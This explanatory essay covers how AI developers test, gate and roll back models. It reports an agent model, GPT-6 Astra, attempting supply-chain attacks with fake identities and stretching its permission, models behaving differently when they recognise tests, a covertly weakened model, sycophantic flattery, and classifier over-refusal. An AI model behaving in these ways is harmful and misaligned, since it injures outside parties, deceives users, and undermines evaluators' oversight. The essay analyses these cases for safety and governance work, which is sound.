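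Astra sometimes responded with a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that the target depends on. In a typical case, it researched the maintainer of an open-source project, wrote the code, created a fake identity, and asked the maintainer to accept a misleadingly described contribution. It tried to deliver the malicious code in 29% of runs.

| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's simulation |
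|---|---|---|
| Temptation | A planted service beside the assigned target | Software projects on the open internet |
| Environment | A hacking benchmark with planted services | Responses written by an AI model |
| Counted here as a failure | A substantial attack on the planted service | An attempt to deliver malicious code |
| Usual cyber safeguards | Off | Off |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% in the launch post, 55% in the system card | 6% |

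The two results for Astra are compatible, because a model can respect one boundary and cross another. The reversal in the models' ranking between the two tests is harder to explain. If Astra were more inclined than Sol to stay within its scope, it should have done better in both.

Differences in skill probably account for part of this. Many of AISI's runs ended because the model could not solve a simulated CAPTCHA or obtain an email address for its fake identity. A weaker model fails at these steps more often, so the rate of complete attacks measures ability as well as willingness. A later AISI study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), looked at the reasons models gave for not completing such attacks. These included the attack being harmful or out of scope, as well as practical obstacles. A model that stops because of an obstacle may continue once it can overcome that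 obstacle.

AISI's choice of scenarios matters less. It chose ten of them because Astra had misbehaved in them most often, which would bias a comparison against Astra. But even if all ten count toward the 29%, removing them would lower the figure only to about 27%.

In those ten scenarios, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs, but in only 4 of 49 when Souly and colleagues added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope". Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs in these scenarios, always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and treated this as permission in 44%. An operator can easily add a clear sentence about scope and an automated reply that refuses permission. But a failure rate of 8% after an explicit instruction is far too high for an agent with real internet access.

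Astra's training may also have taught it to leave the infrastructure around a task alone without teaching it the same restraint towards strangers on the internet. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target the honeypot test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

The remaining explanation is that Astra recognised both tests and drew opposite conclusions. It may have avoided the honeypot because it looked like a trap, and attacked the software projects because they looked fake. Astra did sometimes cite the simulation as a reason for attacking. But in an early version of AISI's test, reported in OpenAI's system card, the behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 runs (12%). AISI then made the simulation more realistic, and the published rate was 29%. If Astra attacked only because it saw through the simulation, the rate should have fallen. This is weak evidence,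 since the two versions may differ in other ways.

A combined experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give both models both temptations in the same sealed environment, with working copies of real software projects. They would randomly vary the scope instructions and the signs that the environment is artificial. They would count the first out-of-scope step as well as complete attacks, so that the results depended less on skill. If recognition explains the results, Astra should attack outsiders less as the environment becomes more convincing, and attack the honeypot more as the trap becomes harder to spot. If narrow training explains them, Astra should continue to leave the honeypot alone and attack outsiders, however real the environment looks. Having someone outside OpenAI run the honeypot part would help.

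Until then, anyone who plans to give Astra hard security work with internet access should give more weight to AISI's result. AISI observed the behaviour under roughly those conditions, while OpenAI itself notes that a test with two planted services provides limited evidence about other tasks. For ordinary programming, the replayed Codex tasks, on which Astra did better than Sol, are more relevant. Other models have the same problem. Most of those tested in AISI's later study sometimes took unsanctioned actions, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so most often.

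Sol's results show how much a failure rate depends on the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol tried to cheat, defined as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action, in 12.6% of runs in AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. Sol's measured rates are therefore 6%, 13% and about 50%, and none of them predicts how often it would misbehave for a particular customer.

### Evaluation awareness

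Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make its behaviour in the test unrepresentative. Researchers usually measure it by searching the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, for statements that show this recognition. Apollo found such statements in 41.1% of Astra's test runs, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

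These figures are best read as minimums, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and can do more without written reasoning. Testers can also miss what a model does write. Souly and colleagues found that their tools sometimes overlooked Astra's remarks about the simulation when analysing whole transcripts, so the researchers began to assess each message separately.

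A model that recognises a test may behave better, because it expects someone to grade its actions, or worse, because it expects no real consequences. It can also be wrong about whether something is real. Astra once declared a 64-character string fake because it thought the string had only 63 characters. It sometimes called the same target real and simulated at different points in a run, and it attacked some targets that it had earlier described as probably real. In earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then acted out of scope. It is therefore not very reassuring that a model attacked a target because it believed the target was simulated, since it could wrongly believe the same of a real one.

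In the value-of-information example, suppose a defective system recognises the test half the time and then behaves perfectly. The test's sensitivity falls from 90% to 45%, the expected loss rises from 5.9 to 13.55, and the value of the test drops from 9.1 to 1.45. Less than one week of waiting would cancel the remaining value. If the sensitivity fell below about 36%, the operator should ignore the test and roll back.

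Excluding the runs in which the model mentions a test is a partial remedy. When OpenAI did this with the Codex tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. The excluded runs therefore do not explain Astra's advantage, though it could still come from models recognizing tests without mentioning them.

More realistic tests are probably the better remedy. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in only 9.6% of the replayed Codex tasks, far less than in Apollo's scenarios. When OpenAI had Sol pick the original run from a pair, Sol chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. AISI gave its simulator tools for details it often got wrong, and had it go back and correct a response when the model under test noticed a mistake.

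Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found do not provide substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. This seems right for scenarios that a model recognises as tests half the time, but the replayed tasks still provide some evidence about Astra's behaviour in ordinary coding work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo was also cautious because it had just three days to test Astra, and only two of them with high-volume access to a version whose reasoning it could read. It had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5. Outside evaluators have often depended on developers for access and for permission to publish. When METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

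In a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw chains of thought.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees now had access much like that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

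Embedded evaluators can do things that a three-day visitor cannot, such as repeating a company's own test with a different trap or following up a strange result for weeks. But the agreed scope could still keep them away from the most worrying system. Delaying a finding can be as damaging as redacting it, because customers can't use a finding published after the model's release to decide whether to adopt the model on the first day. METR states in its pilot report that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Every such report could include a similar statement as a simple safeguard.

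## Adjusting thresholds

Changing an operating threshold is usually the fastest response to doubts about a system. If an insurer worries that its chatbot is helping people commit fraud, it can lower the score at which a classifier blocks messages, and the classifier will immediately start blocking more of them. The insurer can restore the old threshold just as quickly, but it can't undo the refusals that honest customers received in the meantime.

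Adjusting a capability threshold or a standard of evidence changes what people require of a system without changing the system itself. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). No existing model behaved differently as a result, but OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold while staff collected more evidence.

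### Where to set an operating threshold

The best setting depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Blocking the request has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_FP, because the block is a mistake only if the request is harmless. Allowing it has an expected cost of p · C_FN. The operator should block when allowing costs more, which is when

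p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for blocking is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The operator should then block even a request that is 98% likely to be harmless. The same formula gives the 15% threshold for rolling back in the earlier testing example, where a needless rollback meant a loss of 15 and failing to roll back a defective system meant an extra loss of 85.

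The formula assumes that the classifier's score is a calibrated probability. If only 2 in 1,000 of the requests scored at 1% are harmful, blocking at that score is too strict. The harm from each kind of error is often harder to estimate than the probabilities. An insurer can estimate what a fake receipt costs it, but nobody knows whether missing a request for help with a biological weapon is ten thousand or ten billion times as bad as a false alarm. The best threshold differs by a factor of a million between the two.

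An operator can also reduce the harm from a false alarm by offering something better than a refusal. Suppose a refusal does 1 unit of harm to a user, an answer from a weaker model does 0.2 units, and a miss causes 99 units. Sending suspicious requests to the weaker model then lowers the best threshold from 1% to 0.2%, so the operator can be stricter.

Similar reasoning applies to the standard of evidence. If wrongly keeping the chatbot is nine times as bad as wrongly stopping it, the insurer should keep it only when it is more than 90% sure that keeping it is right. That would justify its standard of 0.9. Srivastava and Sah would object that their Conf(D|E) is not a probability about the world, but on any reading, the standard should rise as wrongly keeping the chatbot becomes worse relative to wrongly stopping it.

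### Rare harms and wrongful blocks

When harm is rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. For example, a hypothetical service might receive a million requests, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier's looser setting catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the harmless ones. The stricter setting catches 99% and blocks 5%. The table gives each false alarm a weight of 1.

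| | No classifier | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Benign requests blocked | 0 | 9,999 | 49,995 |
| Harmful share of blocked requests | – | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 99 | 9,900 | 10,494 | 50,094 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 509,999 | 149,995 |

The stricter setting catches four more harmful requests and wrongly blocks about 40,000 more benign ones, or roughly 10,000 for each extra catch. It is worth using only if a miss does about 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a miss does only 99 times as much harm, even the looser setting is slightly worse than no classifier, because fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are harmful. The operator should then look for a setting that blocks far fewer requests.

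These figures depend heavily on how often users make harmful requests. Among users who make them at ten times the rate, there are only about 1,000 wrongful blocks for each additional harmful request caught. An operator that can estimate its users' risk should therefore treat higher-risk and lower-risk users differently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such a policy for GPT-6 Astra, which refuses a broader range of risky hacking requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

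Counting single requests also understates the value of a stricter threshold against a determined attacker, who can try again. If the classifier has a 95% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, the attacker has an even chance of getting through at least once in about 14 attempts. At 99%, this takes 69 attempts, which gives the operator more time to notice and close the account.

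### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic faced this trade-off when it publicly released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model was very capable at hacking and biology, so classifiers sent suspicious requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to trigger on many requests that it knew were probably benign. Anthropic calls these requests a safety margin. The margin was much larger than at any previous launch, and Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests.

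A wide margin reduces the number of misses and makes some jailbreaks, or attempts to get around the classifier, less useful. Many jailbreaks only slightly extend what a user can get, which gives an attacker little if the nearest blocked requests are harmless. But the wide margin also made the model refuse ordinary work. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

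Anthropic could have kept the model back until its classifiers were more precise, but it estimated that this would have delayed the release by weeks or months, including for the many users who never ask about biology. Given that delay, starting with strict thresholds and loosening them later seems reasonable, because the company cannot take back dangerous instructions it gave out in June but can still give a biologist a better answer in August.

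The next adjustment made the cybersecurity safeguards stricter still. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more benign requests during routine programming. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. An attacker therefore gained very little when the safeguards missed the technique, so the extra false alarms are hard to justify by the formula. They may still have been justified because the US government had imposed export controls after learning of the Amazon report, and Anthropic had suspended the model.

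#### The hidden safeguards

Anthropic at first had Fable 5 give deliberately weakened responses to requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models, and concealed this from the users who made them. It disclosed the practice in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that about 0.03% of traffic would be affected. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected within hours, including some who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible.

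*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard, which was about false positives. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. This is an advantage, but hiding the safeguard makes the remaining false positives almost impossible to find. A researcher who gets a poor answer without knowing why will blame the model or the question. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on AI research tasks could also have underestimated what it can do. Since the change, flagged requests visibly go to the weaker Opus 4.8, and a user who thinks this is a mistake can complain.

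#### The August update

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the steps. Staff rewrote the rules that tell the classifier what to block, spelling out benign uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use requests. (Dual-use requests, for instance in virology, can serve both medicine and weapons.)

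Moving a threshold changes which requests are blocked, but not how the classifier ranks them by suspicion. If the classifier ranks a question about blood test results as more suspicious than a disguised question about a toxin, no threshold will allow the first and block the second. Retraining can correct the ranking and so reduce false positives without increasing false negatives.

The 85% figure alone does not prove a real improvement. In the invented example, moving from the stricter setting to the looser one cuts wrongful blocks by 80% but lets four more harmful requests through. Anthropic's account of the retraining and the checks makes a real improvement likely, but the company did not publish the share of harmful requests missed before and after. It also says the boundary between allowed and blocked requests moved, so some of the 85% may come from a smaller safety margin. Substantial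 restrictions also remain, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

### Errors that a strict threshold hides

An operator needs to know how often the current threshold is wrong to adjust it well, and a strict threshold makes this harder to find out. Suppose the insurer blocks every message that its classifier rates as at least 1% likely to be attempted fraud. It may later discover a fake claim if it lets a fraudulent message through, but if it blocks an honest customer, there is no claim to examine, and the mistake looks just like a correct block. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the operator learns the outcome (the label) only for cases that its own decisions have selected.

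The missing outcomes can make a bad threshold look good. As the insurer becomes stricter, fraud among the allowed messages becomes rarer, and managers may conclude the classifier is working well. If the insurer then retrains the classifier only on messages with known outcomes, the new version has no examples from the blocked range and may repeat the same mistake for years.

#### Letting some cases through at random

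The insurer can recover the evidence by letting through a random sample of the messages it would otherwise block. Suppose 10,000 messages a month receive scores between 1% and 5%. The insurer lets through a random tenth of them, follows up the resulting claims, and finds fraud in 3 of the 1,000. The estimated rate is 0.3%, with an upper 95% confidence limit of about 0.9%, so the classifier has overestimated the risk in this range.

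If a miss is still counted as 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, blocking the whole range does as much harm each month as about 9,970 false alarms, and allowing it does as much as about 2,970. The insurer should stop blocking these messages. The trial month was itself worthwhile, because the three frauds did as much harm as 297 false alarms, while 997 honest customers got help. If the true fraud rate had been 5%, the trial would have done more harm than blocking the same messages, by the equivalent of about 4,000 false alarms, and the insurer would have learned that its caution was justified.

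The sample must be random, because employees who choose which messages to admit will pick the ones that look safest, and the measured fraud rate will be too low. The company must also record that each message had a one in ten chance of admission, so that each admitted case can count as ten when it estimates its overall error rate or retrains the classifier. It should randomly select customers rather than individual messages. Otherwise, a fraudster who sends the same message seven times has a better than even chance of getting it through.

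#### When random admission is unacceptable

This is a sensible way to learn about fake receipts, because each mistake does little harm. It would be reckless for requests that might help someone build a biological weapon, because the harm from a single miss could outweigh everything learned from the other requests, so Anthropic has to find out by other means whether its biology classifier is too strict.

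Experts can read a sample of the blocked requests and judge which were harmless. This takes few resources, but the text may not reveal what the user wanted. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Staff could also have the strong model answer blocked requests in a sealed environment, where the user never sees the answers, and ask experts whether those answers would have been dangerous.

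A company can also relax the threshold only for people whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic has a programme of this kind for life scientists. Such a programme can show how often the ordinary classifier obstructs legitimate research, but verified scientists differ from the public, so a year without misuse among them would be weak evidence of what would happen if everyone had the same access.

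In medicine, the hidden errors can instead be missed cases. If a hospital sends only patients with suspicious scans for a biopsy, it learns about its false positives but may not hear about the cancers it missed until much later. To look for them sooner, a second doctor can reread a random sample of the cleared scans. This carries no physical risk for the patients, whereas random biopsies of apparently healthy people would be hard to defend.

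### Revising capability thresholds

AI developers use capability thresholds to commit themselves in advance. Each threshold pairs an ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, with a consequence, such as stronger security before release. As developers learn more about their models, they sometimes change the ability, the consequence or both. If they make a change when a model is close to the threshold, it may be an honest correction or a way to avoid an inconvenient promise, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which.

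#### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Many of its safety plans became public goals, and it will grade its own progress toward them.

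The case that the revision reflected learning is strongest on measurement. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and those results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A similar problem had arisen with AI research. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating such research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

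Ambiguous measurements are a good reason to redefine a threshold, but a much weaker reason to reduce the consequences of crossing it. When nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a developer can still apply the safeguards, as Anthropic did in the unclear cases. Anthropic argued for weaker consequences because of competition. It said that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

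This may be right, but Anthropic based the revision on a forecast, not a test result. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the situation Anthropic fears has not yet arisen, though it looks likely enough to prepare for. In Anthropic's favour, it changed the policy openly and before reaching the highest levels, where it would have been more tempted to break its old promise. It also says it will delay development if it has a significant lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

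Critics say Anthropic broke a promise. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes at Anthropic, answers that making such specific commitments was the mistake and that aspirational goals work better. Even if he is right about the goals, the critics have a point about trust, because people may have relied on the promise when they decided to work for Anthropic or concluded that the industry could regulate itself.

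#### A threshold redefined twice

Whether the threshold for automated AI research has been crossed can depend on how it is defined. Version 3.0 described the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either that AI progress as a whole had doubled in speed or that researchers had become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress as a whole. In July, it revised the definition again to cover the case where other sources of progress are slowing down.

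Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year and still do, but would now improve by only 5 without help from AI systems. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would otherwise be. Under the July version, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and the trend here is steady. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means AI could account for half of the progress in AI without triggering the strongest recommendations.

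#### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) did not specify safeguards for models with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, which can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. If one did, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, noted that the responses to Critical thresholds did not yet exist.

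On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level. Eleven days later, Axios reported that the company was still rewriting the framework. By then OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, moved work on Astra to more secure environments and expanded its monitoring. Some Astra training continued under the new controls. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

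OpenAI deserves some credit for applying the Critical label to its own model, since a company that wanted to avoid the consequences could have called the evidence ambiguous. But it decided what a Critical model requires when it already had one and was waiting to release it, and then judged for itself that it had met the requirement. Part of its evidence was the honeypot test, on which Astra performed perfectly, but AISI's simulation later that month produced very different results.

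The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly, find that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier position that it would not release any model above "medium risk". If several companies adopted such a clause, each could lower its requirements to just above those of the least careful company. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether it is met.

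### Rules for changing a threshold

Thresholds become outdated if a developer never revises them. The 2023 policies date from when language models were mostly chat interfaces, and some revisions since then have added requirements. Anthropic introduced a new threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in March 2025. OpenAI began to require safety cases after the events of summer 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Governance has to allow such corrections without letting a developer excuse itself whenever a result is unwelcome.

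A useful rule would be to apply a looser threshold only to models whose testing has not yet begun, but a stricter one at once. A developer with a badly drawn threshold would then have to keep unnecessary safeguards for one more model. At the current pace of releases, that usually means a few months, which seems tolerable. Developers could also publish their results under both the old and the new definition, so that readers could judge the revision for themselves. In the example of AI-assisted progress, Anthropic would report that the rate was double what it would have been without AI help, but no higher than in the past.

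Who decides also matters. Srivastava and Sah would separate the people who produce evidence from those who verify it, and have a board or governance committee set the standards. Anthropic's arrangement is partly similar. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company publishes every new version with a list of changes.

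But nobody outside Anthropic has to agree to a change in a threshold. Roughly once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. A company that loosened a threshold by the correct procedure and then met it would pass. Outside reviewers would be more useful if they also assessed the reasons for each decision to loosen a threshold before it took effect.

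When the evidence falls short, an operator can often narrow the system's use instead of lowering the standard, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends. The insurer, whose confidence is 0.7 against a standard of 0.9, could limit its chatbot to the older policies it has handled well for a year. The standard would stay at 0.9, and the company would make a smaller decision that its evidence can support.

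Developers could also give up control of the thresholds. Anthropic writes that third parties should probably decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. OpenAI has proposed common limits that would rise as confidence in safety techniques improves. Developers would show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A shared number would be harder to reinterpret than a phrase like "dramatic acceleration". But perplexity is only loosely related to particular dangers, because two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in hacking ability.

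## Rolling back to an earlier version

Tightening a threshold helps only if a classifier can pick out the bad cases. If an update has made the insurer's chatbot explain policies badly in ordinary conversations, no threshold will fix the answers. If the insurer has prepared for a rollback, it can instead restore the version it ran before the update. It can do this without knowing what went wrong, which makes rollback attractive in the first days after a fault appears.

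### What an operator needs beforehand

A rollback requires a checkpoint of the old model, but the checkpoint is rarely enough. Restoring an older model would not have fixed any of the Claude Code faults of 2026, for example, because they were in the surrounding software. Staff also need saved copies of the system prompt (the standing instructions given before each conversation), the settings, and the safety classifiers with their thresholds. If nobody at the insurer recorded which prompt ran with which model, staff can only restore something similar to the old chatbot.

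The old version must also work with today's data and tools. Last year's chatbot would describe policies that the insurer no longer sells. If the claims database has changed since then, the chatbot might save customers' answers in the wrong fields.

Running the old version takes computing capacity. When OpenAI made several older models available again in August 2025, it offered GPT-4.5 only to Pro subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "it costs a lot of GPUs" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Few operators can keep a complete second set of servers idle. An operator with 10% spare capacity can load the old version there, move a tenth of its users to it, and reuse the servers this frees for the next tenth. If each round takes two hours, including checks, the whole rollback takes 20 hours. An insurer that rents its model from a developer also depends on that developer to keep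 the old version available.

Finally, someone must have the authority to act. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, adapted cybersecurity incident plans to advanced AI models. They recommend that developers decide in advance which events trigger a response, who makes the decision, and who takes over if senior managers are unavailable. They draw partly on Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the production line can pull to stop the line. A similar rule seems right for a rollback to last week's version, since an unnecessary one usually does little harm. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend that developers agree on a fallback with customers whose work is safety-critical, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff.

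### From the decision to a verified restoration

With these things in place, a careful rollback has seven steps:

1. Limit the harm at once, for example by changing the system prompt or sending risky questions to human staff.
2. Choose the most recent version that lacks the fault. This may not be the previous one if the fault developed gradually.
3. Save the faulty version and its logs, because investigators will need them.
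4. Test the old version on current cases, including the ones that raised the alarm and any security flaws that staff have repaired since.
5. Move a small share of users, check for errors, and then move the rest.
6. Confirm that the old version is running everywhere and that the fault is gone.
7. Tell users what happened, and look for people whom the faulty version harmed.

Operators can easily leave the sixth step half done by confirming from a server log that the old version is running without checking whether complaints have stopped. The insurer should check the complaint rate again, since that is what revealed the problem.

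### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented rollback of a consumer chatbot followed an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

OpenAI tested many small changes separately, merged them into one model and then evaluated the result. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them turned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into an additional reward signal, a score the training algorithm uses to determine which answers to favour.

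Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch evaluations measured it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and launched the update.

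OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it appeared, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings used in training, and a model that learns to please people will score well on those ratings.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early use over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025), Altman announced on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and that paying subscribers would follow.

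OpenAI therefore needed about three days to recognise the problem and one to reverse it. A slower rollout would have helped more than a faster rollback. The update went from a small test group to everyone in about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). If OpenAI had held the update at 5% of users over the weekend, it would probably have received the same complaints and exposed far fewer people.

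#### Changes to the launch process

OpenAI had previously used its evaluations of problems such as hallucination (made-up facts) and deception mostly to track progress. After the rollback, it promised that these problems, as well as poor reliability or personality, could block a launch even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' judgement. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would try a model before launch. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

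The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 suggests that a model's behaviour can now block its launch. Business Today's *OpenAI cancels new AI model launch last minute over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model was less lazy but that, besides the problem with its scope, it fell short in how it told users about its work. In April 2025, good results elsewhere had outweighed the doubts. The 2025 promises may not fully explain the change, because OpenAI was also under pressure after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

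#### Evidence from the rollback

After the rollback, OpenAI reported that users again had a version with more balanced behaviour. This supports the view that the update caused the problem, since ChatGPT's users changed little between Friday and Tuesday. The evidence is imperfect because the new system prompt had already reduced the sycophancy before the old model returned, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to compare the versions.

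OpenAI could not tell from the rollback which change was responsible, because it removed all of them together. The same problem affects any intervention that changes several things at once. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It particularly suspected the user ratings. This is plausible, but the evidence came from OpenAI's analysis of the training, and the rollback would have looked the same if the fresher data had been to blame. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train versions with only some of the three changes, and there are six such versions.

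### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback does not correct answers the system has already given. OpenAI acknowledged that the sycophantic model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Infobae mentions a user who wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine. That person would not learn from a rollback that they should see a doctor. The insurer is better placed than OpenAI to correct past answers because it knows its customers. It can list everyone who asked about a claim while the faulty version was running, check the answers and write to those who received wrong ones.

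Rollback also fails if other people have copies of the model. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, anyone can download them and keep running that version, and the developer cannot make them switch to a better one. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because the restrictions they discuss are largely unenforceable for such models. Theft of a closed model's weights creates the same problem. A developer who plans to publish weights therefore has good reason to offer the model through its own servers first, when it can still withdraw a faulty version.

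#### The removal and return of GPT-4o

People also adapt to the version they use. After two days, few will have built anything around an update, but after six months a rollback may break their work. OpenAI saw how strong this reliance can be in August 2025, when it moved users to a newer model rather than back to an older one. It made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested loudly, and within days OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back. By 12 August, all paying users could select it again. OpenAI had continued to offer its older models to software developers, which probably made the return easier. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes Altman admitting that suddenly removing models that people depended on in their work "was a mistake".

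Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 13% described practical dependence on the model, and about 27% expressed emotional attachment to it. One user with a creative business called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". Many users also objected to having no choice, which Lai identifies as a key reason individual complaints became a collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so the percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general. The posts do show that a company can harm people by removing a version, even if its replacement is better on most tests.

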